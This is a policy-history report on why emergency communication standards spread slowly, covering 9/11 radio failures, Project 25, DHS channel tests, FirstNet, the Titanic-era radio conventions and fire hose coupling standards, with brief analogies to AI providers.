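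Fire chiefs tested the repeater at 9:05. The chief at the console could not transmit, and apparently could not hear a colleague either, perhaps because the volume was down. They decided that the repeater was broken and did without it. But it was working, at least partly, and two chiefs in the South Tower used it for about 15 minutes. No chief outside that tower knew it was working, so the senior chief in the tower could not at first reach the others to ask for more firefighters.

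The police and fire departments also ran separate operations from command posts in different places. That July, the mayor had issued a directive naming a lead agency for each kind of emergency, but each department still considered itself autonomous. When a police rescue team tried to check in with the fire chiefs in the North Tower lobby, the chiefs turned it away. The fire department's communications van could receive the police helicopters' channel, but it was being repaired, and the backup van could not receive that channel.

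The 9/11 Commission rejects a popular account that police pilots saw the collapse coming and firefighters died because they could not hear the warning. At 9:51 a pilot warned that large pieces of the South Tower looked about to fall, but no pilot predicted that either tower would collapse until the South Tower had done so at 9:59. A fire department boat immediately reported that collapse on the department's dispatch channel, but the news did not reach the chiefs at the scene. The case for a link to the helicopters is strongest for the period after that collapse, because pilots sent three messages between 10:08 and 10:22 questioning the condition of the North Tower, which fell at 10:28.

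| What went wrong | Main cause | Would compatible radios have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire chiefs could not hear police helicopters | Separate channels | Yes, if somebody had been listening |
| Chiefs gave up on a working repeater | A button nobody pressed | No |
| Firefighters talked over each other | Too many users on one channel | No, and extra users could have made it worse |
| News of the first collapse did not reach the chiefs | A breakdown within the fire department | No |
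| Many Port Authority police missed their evacuation order | They lacked access to the channel | Only with the right channel programmed |
| Some off-duty firefighters heard nothing | They had no radios | No |

### How much the investigators blamed the radios

At most 32 of the fire companies that commanders had sent into the North Tower were inside it, and at least 24 of these received the instruction to leave, by radio or from other rescuers. Many of their members died anyway because they stopped to help civilians, tried to regroup or did not realise how urgent the order was. The 9/11 Commission therefore concluded that the failure of the fire department's radios contributed to the deaths in that tower but "was not the primary cause". This finding does not cover the department's inability to talk to the police. The Commission thought there were too many variables to estimate how many deaths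 the poor coordination between departments had caused.

The standards institute NIST carried out a separate investigation and had interviewed 68 members of the fire department and 25 of the police by October 2004. In its final report the next year, NIST blamed communications more than the other investigation had. It concluded that inadequate equipment and slow sharing of information had probably led to rescuers' deaths, and that a third to a half of radio messages at the busiest times were incomplete or impossible to understand. The two investigations' findings conflict less than they seem to, because NIST counted failures to share information as well as equipment failures, and sharing information depends partly on command.

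The response at the Pentagon that day supports the emphasis on command. Agencies also had trouble communicating there and at the crash site in Pennsylvania. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Emergency Communications* quotes the conclusion that a problem found at "three very different sites" was clearly widespread. But the 9/11 Commission judged the Pentagon response mainly a success, and credited trust between local agencies, a shared command system and regional planning. The Pentagon has only five floors above ground, which made the job easier, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

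Later accounts were less careful. Thomas Kean, who had chaired the Commission, said in 2011 that people die when firefighters cannot talk to police, and that "they died because of that on 9-11" (AviationPros, *9/11 Commission heads issue security-gap warning*). A NIST bulletin, *How 9/11 Changed Me and First Responder Communications*, describes incompatible radios as a factor in the failure to evacuate the 343 firefighters who died. This explanation is easier to remember, and it leads naturally to buying new radios. The Commission had also wanted the federal government to withhold homeland security money from places that did not adopt a common command system (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2004).

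### Katrina destroyed the networks

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005. Kean blamed incompatible radios for deaths there as well, but much of the trouble came from storm damage to the equipment. The New Orleans police radio system was down for about three days. Officers fell back on a few channels shared with neighbouring agencies, and too many people tried to talk at once.

A common radio standard does little to help two agencies whose towers have no power. They need backup generators, spare towers or radios that can reach each other directly. An emergency channel between AI companies could fail in the same way if it ran on a cloud host that the incident had disabled.

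### What Project 25 standardised first

Project 25 divides a radio system into eight interfaces, the points where one part connects to another. The group started with the common air interface, the signal that travels between radios, and finished it in four years. Manufacturers then waited 12 years for another interface they could use.

| Interface | What it connects | Defined |
|---|---|---|
| Common air interface | A radio with another radio or a base station | 1989–93 |
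| Fixed station interface | A base station with the rest of its network | 2005–07 |
| Console interface | A dispatcher's desk with the network | 2005–07 |
| Inter-RF subsystem interface | One agency's network with another's | 2005–07 |

Starting with the air interface was reasonable, since nothing else works without it. But two neighbouring cities with their own trunked networks also need the last interface in the table, which had no standard until at least 16 years after the project began. Until then, the cities had to buy from the same manufacturer, pay for special equipment to link their networks, or leave them unlinked.

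GAO found that even the finished parts were ambiguous, so manufacturers interpreted them differently and their products did not always work together. Nobody was testing for compatibility. According to Route Fifty's *IG sees flaws in DHS' approach to interoperability standards* (2006), DHS had adopted no equipment standards by April 2006 and was supporting Project 25 instead.

DHS later set up a testing programme. Manufacturers test their products in laboratories that DHS recognises, several of which the manufacturers own, and publish their own declarations of compliance. The tests cover only some features, and many features of the standard are optional. A fire department and a police force can therefore both buy compliant radios and still be unable to talk to each other.

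| The fire department's radio | The police force's radio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has no encryption | Encrypts every call | Firefighters cannot understand the police |
| Uses the standard encryption | Uses the manufacturer's own encryption | Neither can understand the other's encrypted calls |
| Uses the standard encryption | Uses the same encryption with a different key | The same |
| Supports only the first version of the standard | Is on a network that uses the second, which fits two conversations into one channel | The fire radio cannot join |
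| Covers only VHF | Covers only UHF | No contact |

A purchasing officer who sees "Project 25 compliant" would reasonably expect more than this. The label would be more useful if a radio had to support a core set of features, including one form of encryption, and successfully call a competitor's radio to earn it.

### Federal grants before the standard was ready

From 2003 to 2005, DHS gave states and localities $2.15 billion for compatible communications and strongly encouraged them to spend it on Project 25 radios, which cost considerably more than other radios. GAO concluded that departments were buying fewer, more expensive radios that might bring little benefit, and recommended more flexible grant rules until the standards were complete and the products were certified. DHS refused, partly because it thought this would undermine the final negotiations with manufacturers.

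Both had a point. Manufacturers have little reason to finish a standard if nobody promises to buy the result. But DHS was paying extra for compatibility nobody had checked, so manufacturers got the money whether or not their radios worked with other companies' radios. If DHS had paid the higher price only for radios that passed a joint test, it would have kept the promise to buy and given manufacturers a reason to fix the faults.

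The government's planning advice did not help much either. SAFECOM, a federal programme that began in 2001, had 18 to 24 months to connect agencies at every level of government. Six years later, its officials hoped for a minimum level of interoperability by 2008 and could not say when full interoperability would follow. The programme had spent $9.2 million on a statement of what emergency communications require and $2.7 million on a framework for designing systems. Officials in four of the 15 states and localities that GAO visited did not know that SAFECOM existed, and six of the ten places that knew about these two documents had used neither. Officials there said the documents were too long and abstract. The framework was about 270 pages long. Seven places used a simpler SAFECOM chart to assess their progress.

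### One successful user out of 479

DHS was a good test of whether standard equipment was enough. It brought together 22 federal agencies in 2003, had about 123,000 radio users, and could in principle tell all of them what to do. In 2009 it told its agencies how to program a common channel, including what name and frequency to use.

*DHS' Oversight of Interoperable Communications* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) describes a test of 479 radio users. Inspectors chose the simplest possible task, a call from one radio to another on the common channel without any supporting network. Only one user succeeded. Of the others, 345 did not know about the channel, 118 knew about it but could not find it, and 15 found an old channel inherited from the Treasury.

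The inspectors then downloaded the settings from 382 of these users' radios, and also looked for a second channel meant for all federal agencies.

| Settings | DHS common channel | Federal channel |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency missing | 205 radios | 111 radios |
| Frequency present, but another setting wrong | 99 | 170 |
| Everything correct | 78 | 101 |

Only 78 of the 382 radios had the right settings, so the chance that two radios picked at random would both be set correctly was about 4%. Even with a correctly programmed radio, at least 77 people could not make the call. Radio technicians could have fixed the settings in every radio over a few months, but most users would still have failed because they lacked training.

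The 99 radios with the right frequency but wrong settings also listed the channel under 23 different names, so an officer told to switch to the common channel might have scrolled past it. In 2004, GAO had recommended common names for emergency channels.

The DHS Office of Inspector General blamed the lack of anyone with the authority to make the agencies cooperate. DHS had created a series of offices and committees for radio since 2003, but none could enforce its recommendations, and the common channel was optional. The newest office relied on agreements that would let each agency decide how much to participate. The inspectors recommended a body that could compel them to cooperate. DHS replied that its existing structure had the necessary authority, which is hard to reconcile with the test results.

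Inspectors returned in 2015 and tested 17 users from three of the agencies. Seven (41%) could use the channel (Jefferson Public Radio, 2015). The inspectors called this "little improvement". Although 41% is far better than 0.2%, their caution was reasonable because 17 people are too few to represent a department of that size. At one Transportation Security Administration site, none of the radios they checked had the channel (The Washington Times, 2015). An official also told them that the agencies were not training users to find it. The new radio directives were still drafts, and the DHS Office of Inspector General could not get a completion date.

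### FirstNet in 2026

By 2011 American emergency services were using more than 55,000 separate radio networks, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Congressional reform and interoperability still plagued by systematic problems*. Their associations wanted a single new network for data such as maps, pictures and video, but a dispute over 10 megahertz of spectrum delayed it. CBS News' *Emergency radio woes persist 10 years after 9/11* explains that Congress could either give the spectrum to emergency services or auction it to a phone company that would have to give emergency calls priority.

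In 2012 Congress passed a law that gave radio frequencies to emergency services and created the First Responder Network Authority, or FirstNet, an independent body inside the Commerce Department's NTIA. In 2017 FirstNet awarded AT&T a $6.5 billion contract to build its network and run it until 2042. More than 18,500 public safety agencies had signed up by February 2022, according to StateScoop's *Congressional watchdog urges lawmakers to act to save FirstNet*.

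FirstNet avoids much of the trouble that Project 25 had, because agencies subscribe to a working service and don't have to make their own networks compatible. But most departments still use radios for urgent voice calls, since radios can connect two people directly when every tower is down. Subscribing is also voluntary. During the Maui wildfires of 2023, few local emergency workers had subscriptions, and the county's fire chief later wrote that the department was not using FirstNet devices. The Commerce Department's inspector general also found that the service was not sufficiently available during the fires.

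FirstNet's legal authority expires in February 2027. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization*, reports that the House passed a bill in April to extend it through fiscal 2037, but that by mid-November the Senate had neither taken up that bill nor introduced its own. The House bill would increase the number of board members with public safety experience from three to five, end FirstNet's status as an independent authority, and require NTIA to approve many of its decisions. Supporters want closer supervision because the inspector general found that senior FirstNet officials had tried to interfere with audits. The National League of Cities supports the bill. The influential Fraternal Order of Police wants the board to stay in charge because emergency workers have guaranteed seats on it.

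The network would probably keep running after a lapse, since AT&T's contract has 15 years left. But the 2012 law does not specify who would supervise AT&T, a gap that GAO asked Congress to close almost five years ago in *Public-Safety Broadband Network* (2022). FirstNet is still operating as usual, and in September its board approved 220 more cell sites (Neenan, 2026, *FirstNet Authority Board Clears Orders for 220 New Cell Sites*).

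### Britain's single network

Britain moved its police forces onto a single national voice network, Airwave, between 2001 and 2005. Fire and ambulance services followed over the next few years. This was easier than it would have been in the United States because Britain had about 50 police forces, compared with roughly 18,000 in the United States, and Britain's central government paid much of the bill.

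A single network largely solved Britain's problem of incompatible radios between services, but it did not guarantee coverage. When bombs exploded on London's Underground in July 2005, emergency workers' radios often did not work in the tunnels. Britain has also become dependent on one supplier, a problem American departments have at least partly avoided. Motorola bought Airwave in 2016, and in 2023 the competition regulator capped its prices after finding them far above competitive levels. The government cannot easily leave because the replacement network is years late.

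### Why adoption was so slow

Lack of money, the most common explanation, does not explain the results at DHS, whose agencies had spent about $430 million on radio equipment, infrastructure and maintenance and owned radios that could do the job. It may well be the right explanation for a small volunteer fire department. States and localities had received $18.5 billion in DHS grants for emergency communications by 2012. More money also did little good where nobody coordinated the spending. GAO found that the four states it studied had generally bought equipment without using a strategic plan for connecting their agencies.

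Radios also last a long time. Suppose every department replaces its radios once every 15 years, each at a different time, and a perfect standard appears tomorrow. After five years, a third of departments will have the new radios, but only one in nine pairs of neighbours will both have them. Replacing equipment early is expensive and can be risky. New York's fire department introduced digital radios in March 2001 and withdrew them within days, after a firefighter's call for help went unheard. Long equipment life explains a slow start, but by 2012 Project 25's air interface was 19 years old, which is longer than the 15-year replacement cycle assumed here.

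Manufacturers' incentives probably explain most of the delay in the standard itself. A city that owns one manufacturer's trunked network has to keep buying that manufacturer's radios, so a company with many such customers loses by making its products compatible with competitors' radios. The timing fits this explanation. From 1993 to 2005, Project 25 completed nothing that manufacturers could use. Then a congressional committee encouraged NIST to consider issuing interim standards, and Project 25 defined three interfaces in two years. If the technical work had been the main obstacle, pressure from Congress would not have helped so quickly. Grants may also have helped by giving manufacturers a large market for Project 25 radios.

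Local autonomy made coordination harder. A mayor who pays extra so that the next county's firefighters can call for help gets little credit from local voters. Departments also have good reasons to want different equipment, as the sheriff and the city fire chief did. But central control does not solve the problem by itself. New York's police and fire commissioners both answered to the same mayor in 2001, and DHS had a single secretary who could have made the common channel compulsory.

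Lack of routine use best explains why people with suitable equipment still could not connect. Most of the DHS employees in the 2012 test had never heard of the common channel because their daily work did not require it. New York's firefighters switched on their repeater only for emergencies, so the chiefs had little chance to learn about the second button. If the repeater had been on all the time, as the Port Authority recommended, they might have discovered the problem at a small fire in the building. If neighbouring departments used their common channel for every joint call, including minor car crashes, they would quickly find out whose radios lacked it, at almost no cost.

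## Ship distress calls and fire hose couplings

Ships' radios and city fire hydrants had compatibility problems long before police radios did. In 1906 governments agreed that ships and shore stations must exchange messages whatever equipment they used. In 1912, less than three months after the Titanic sank, they added rules on when ships had to listen. The United States has had a standard fire hose coupling since 1905, the year after a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore, but by 2004 only 18 of its 48 largest cities had hydrants that fully met the standard. The main reason for the difference seems to be that ships had to obey common rules. It seems to have mattered less that ships met constantly, while each city would have had to pay to change hydrants that outsiders seldom used.

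### The Marconi company and its competitors

Guglielmo Marconi began testing wireless telegraphy on ships in 1897, and his company then built an extensive network of coast stations. The company objected to exchanging messages with stations that used other companies' equipment, and it wrote this restriction into its contracts. Tower, the American ambassador in Berlin, reported in 1906 that agreements with Marconi barred Britain and Italy from exchanging messages with any ship or shore station without Marconi instruments.

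The company argued that its competitors infringed its patents and would get free use of stations it had built at great expense. Other countries feared a monopoly that would give Britain as much control over radio as it had over undersea telegraph cables, according to *1906 international convention held in Berlin, Germany*, an online encyclopedia article. At a 1903 conference, seven countries, including Germany, the United States and France, proposed that coast stations should serve every ship regardless of its equipment (Early Radio History, *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903*).

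### The Berlin convention

Twenty-seven countries signed a convention in Berlin in November 1906, and it took effect on 1 July 1908. The convention, printed in full in the Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), required coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever wireless system they used. The coast station could charge up to 60 centimes a word, which largely answered Marconi's complaint about free use.

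All stations, including naval ones, had to give distress calls absolute priority. A ship in trouble would send the Morse signal now known as SOS. Any station that heard it had to stop its other traffic, and had to answer unless the call named a different station. The priority rule was probably easy to agree on, since Marconi later testified that the convention had copied it from his company.

Countries disagreed more about ordinary messages between ships. The duty to exchange these messages was in a separate agreement that Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign. A British ship could therefore refuse a routine message from a German one, though it had to answer a distress call. Governments could also exempt some coast stations if others nearby served everyone. Italy said it could not ratify the convention until its contracts with Marconi expired or it negotiated an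 earlier date.

The convention had a means of enforcement. Ships needed a government licence for their stations, and operators needed a certificate, which their government could withdraw. If a ship repeatedly broke the rules and its own government did nothing, another country could tell its coast stations to refuse the ship's messages. But no rule required a ship to listen at any particular time.

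### Who was listening when the Titanic sank

The Titanic had two radio operators and kept a constant watch, while the Californian had one operator, Cyril Evans. The British inquiry concluded that the lights the Titanic's crew could see were the Californian's. The timeline below comes from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of those who Survived* and *Testimony of Cyril F. Evans*. The two ships' clocks may have differed by some minutes.

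| Time, 14–15 April 1912 | Titanic | Californian |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 p.m. | Tells Evans to "keep out" | Evans reports that his ship has stopped, surrounded by ice |
| 11:30 p.m. | | Evans goes to bed after a day that began at 7 a.m. |
| 12:15 a.m. | Sends its first distress call | At about this time, an officer visits Evans and picks up the headphones |
| 12:45–1:45 a.m. | Fires about eight rockets | Crew see eight rockets |
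| 2:17 a.m. | Sends its last message | |
| 5:40 a.m. | | The chief officer wakes Evans, who soon learns of the disaster |

The officer who picked up the headphones could not have heard the Titanic because Evans had let the wind-up signal detector run down for the night. The Titanic's operator had been exchanging passengers' private messages with a shore station, and Evans's much stronger signal drowned them out, so Evans did not take "keep out" as an insult. The priority rule covered distress calls but not ice warnings.

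The Carpathia's operator, 58 miles away, heard the Titanic's distress call only because he was still taking off his shoes for bed. In the United States Senate Inquiry's *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi*, Marconi agreed that the call would have gone unheard five minutes later. The Titanic sank, killing about 1,500 people, well before the Carpathia arrived at about 4 a.m.

The Titanic, the Californian and the Carpathia all had Marconi operators and sets that could connect, so incompatible equipment did not cause this failure. But a set could not wake an operator, and most liners carried only one, according to Encyclopedia Titanica's *titanic impact on maritime law*. Marconi told the senators that shipowners "do not like to carry two operators when they can get along with one".

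Governments had not pressed the owners. About two years earlier, a British committee had decided it was too soon to make wireless compulsory on ships, according to the company's magazine, the Marconigraph (1912). American law already required passenger ships to carry wireless, but Kovarik points out that it did not require anyone to listen around the clock.

### The rules of 1912 and 1914

Governments had planned the June 1912 radio conference in London before the Titanic sank. They signed a new convention on 5 July, and it took effect a year later. The text is in H.M. Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913).

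| Rule | Before the Titanic | London convention, from July 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships and coast stations exchange messages | Compulsory from July 1908, with exemptions | Compulsory |
| Ships exchange messages with each other | 21 of the 27 countries agreed | Compulsory for all |
| Distress calls come first | Compulsory from July 1908 | Compulsory |
| Ships' normal wavelength | 300 metres | 600 metres |
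| Radio watch on ships | No rule | Depends on the ship's class |
| Emergency radio with its own power | No rule | Compulsory in the top two classes, unless the main set qualifies |

The 600-metre wavelength, or 500 kilohertz, became the common distress frequency in practice. Ships also used it for everyday calls, as the convention did not reserve it for emergencies. An operator on watch was therefore already listening on the frequency a distress call would use.

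Governments put each ship in one of three classes. The first had to listen continuously and carry at least two fully qualified operators. The second had to listen during set hours and for the first ten minutes of every other hour. The third had no regular duty to listen.

If the Californian had been in the second class that night, someone would have been listening from 1:00 to 1:10. That is 45 minutes after the Titanic's first call but more than an hour before its last. If the ship had been in the third class, Evans could have slept until morning, as he did. The ten-minute rule was also hard on a lone operator, who could never sleep for more than 50 minutes at a time.

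Both official inquiries recommended more than this. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* called for an operator on duty day and night and a backup power supply. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Recommendations*, dated 30 July, called for continuous service on all foreign-going passenger ships and an international conference on safety. Congress acted fastest, passing a law that July that required a constant watch on ships carrying 50 or more people.

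The safety conference produced the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in January 1914. The convention would have required continuous watch on many passenger ships from July 1915, but the First World War prevented it from coming into force as planned. Some countries applied parts of it themselves. Its replacement took effect in 1933, more than 20 years after the Titanic sank.

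The duty to communicate with shore stations, the priority for distress calls and the SOS signal all predated the Titanic disaster. They took time to become habits, and the Titanic's first call was the older "CQD", nearly four years after SOS became the official signal. The disaster mainly changed the rules about listening for calls, which were the most expensive for shipowners.

### The Baltimore fire

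On 7 February 1904, a fire broke out in Baltimore's business district. Fire companies from Washington arrived by train within hours, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants because the screw threads were different. The fire burned for 30 hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004), a study for NIST, reports that only some of the other visiting companies could connect their hoses.

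The Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1914) repeats a shipping company's stronger claim that no engine from Washington, Philadelphia or New York could connect. Neither account estimates how many buildings would have been saved if the threads had matched.

A study that year found about 600 variations of hose coupling across the country. As with Marconi's contracts, some of this variation was deliberate, because it made it harder for a city that owned one manufacturer's hydrants to buy another's.

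Fire chiefs had known about the problem since the Boston fire of 1872. Their association voted for a standard of eight threads per inch in the mid-1870s, six in 1879 and seven and a half in 1891. In 1878 it proposed asking Congress to enforce a standard with penalties, and in 1880 it appealed to state legislatures. Without such a law, cities could ignore every vote. In 1890 a speaker at the chiefs' convention argued that agreeing on one thread mattered far more than which one they chose.

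### The standard of 1905

The year after the Baltimore fire, the National Fire Protection Association settled on seven and a half threads per inch for the common 2½-inch hose, and four threads per inch for the 4½-inch connection that supplies a fire engine's pump. The Bureau of Standards thought six threads would make a stronger hose coupling. But most cities used seven, seven and a half or eight, and many could recut their existing couplings to fit the new standard. Recutting was estimated to work for over 70% of the 2½-inch couplings in use. The association was right to choose the thread that was cheapest to adopt over the mechanically best one.

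Even so, adoption was slow. By 1914 only 287 of about 8,000 cities and towns had couplings and hydrants that met the standard. Three years later, 897 had agreed to adopt it but only 390 were using it. By 1924 the number had reached 700, still less than a tenth of the total. Some cities changed only after a major fire of their own.

The cost of conversion was moderate. St. Louis converted more than 11,000 hydrant outlets at an average of $2.82 each, or about $31,000 in all, plus a dollar for each hose coupling. East St. Louis, across the river, then converted too, because it relied on the larger city for help. When Springfield, Massachusetts, changed its hydrants, three neighbouring cities did the same. The Bureau of Standards expected New York to be reluctant because the city had a very large stock of eight-thread equipment.

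### Hydrants in the 48 largest cities

A century after the Baltimore fire, Seck and Evans studied hydrants in the 48 most populous American cities. No central record of hydrants existed, so they relied mainly on a manufacturer's files and then asked each city's fire chief to check the results.

| Hydrant connections in 2004 | Cities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both hose and pump connections standard | 18 | Baltimore, Boston, Houston, St. Louis |
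| Only the hose connection standard | 22 | Los Angeles, Dallas, Washington |
| Only the pump connection standard | 3 | New York, New Orleans, Oklahoma City |
| Neither standard | 5 | Chicago, San Francisco, Phoenix, Columbus, Cleveland |

The result of 18 out of 48 is less bad than it looks, because 40 of the cities had the standard hose connection. National adoption was also probably higher than in the sample. Big cities have the most hydrants to replace and the least need of outside help, and Seck and Evans found that hydrants in the surrounding districts were generally standard. But Washington, whose fire companies could not connect their hoses in Baltimore in 1904, still had a different pump connection from Baltimore's.

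### Oakland and the limits of adapters

On 20 October 1991 a wind-driven fire swept through the hills of Oakland, California. It killed 25 people and destroyed almost 2,450 houses and 437 apartments. Engines came from surrounding departments, but those with standard 2½-inch couplings could not connect to Oakland's 3-inch hydrant outlets. The mismatch was only one of many problems that day. Oakland replaced all its hydrant connections afterwards.

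An adapter, a short fitting with a different thread at each end, would have solved the problem for any engine that carried the right one. Fire chiefs recommended adapters as early as 1873 to save cities the expense of changing their equipment, and adapters are now common. Departments along the Washington-Maryland border carry them because the pump connections differ.

Adapters are most useful alongside a common standard. They work well between neighbours who know what to bring, but are less dependable in a large disaster, when help may come from far away. If ten cities each have their own thread, an engine that might go to any of the other nine needs nine adapters. If every city fixes standard-thread adapters to its hydrants, the engine needs only one, to connect its own hose to the standard.

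Adapters can also make a problem look solved. In 1914 the Bureau of Standards published a combined list of places that used the standard coupling or had a way to adapt to it, including Oakland, San Francisco and Columbus. Oakland's hydrants still did not fit its neighbours' hoses in 1991, and San Francisco and Columbus had no standard connections in 2004.

### Why ships changed faster than cities

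The clearest difference is that governments could enforce the ship rules, while the hydrant standard was voluntary. A shipowner who hired a second operator knew that competitors had to do the same, but a city that changed its hydrants had no assurance that its neighbours would follow.

Frequent contact explains part of the difference. Ships sent paid messages to shore stations every day, so passengers and owners noticed when stations refused to communicate. The cities around St. Louis and Springfield also suggest that places are more willing to match their couplings when they expect to help each other. But frequent contact did not lead ships to keep a radio watch at night. The Californian and the Titanic had been in touch that evening, and Evans still went to bed because nobody required the Californian to have a second operator.

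Cost explains less than it seems to about why hydrants changed more slowly than ships. Changing a hydrant outlet cost St. Louis less than three dollars, once, whereas a shipowner had to pay a second operator's wages on every voyage. Shipowners resisted, so the change needed a law. Hydrants might have changed much sooner if Congress had passed the law that fire chiefs wanted in 1878, but the chiefs kept changing their minds about the thread and would first have had to settle on one.

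Ships also had two advantages that had little to do with disasters. Wireless was new, so there was less old equipment to replace, and far fewer people had to agree. Marconi told the United States Senate Inquiry that in Britain his company had equipped hundreds of ships and its competitors no more than about ten. An agreement among 27 governments and one dominant company could change most of the world's ship radio, while the hydrant standard needed separate decisions by 8,000 cities and towns. The few large AI providers are in a similar position to the early wireless companies, while the many deployers are more like the cities.

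Two cases cannot show how much each of these differences mattered. They do suggest that a disaster alone is not enough to spread a standard, because Baltimore had a disaster too.
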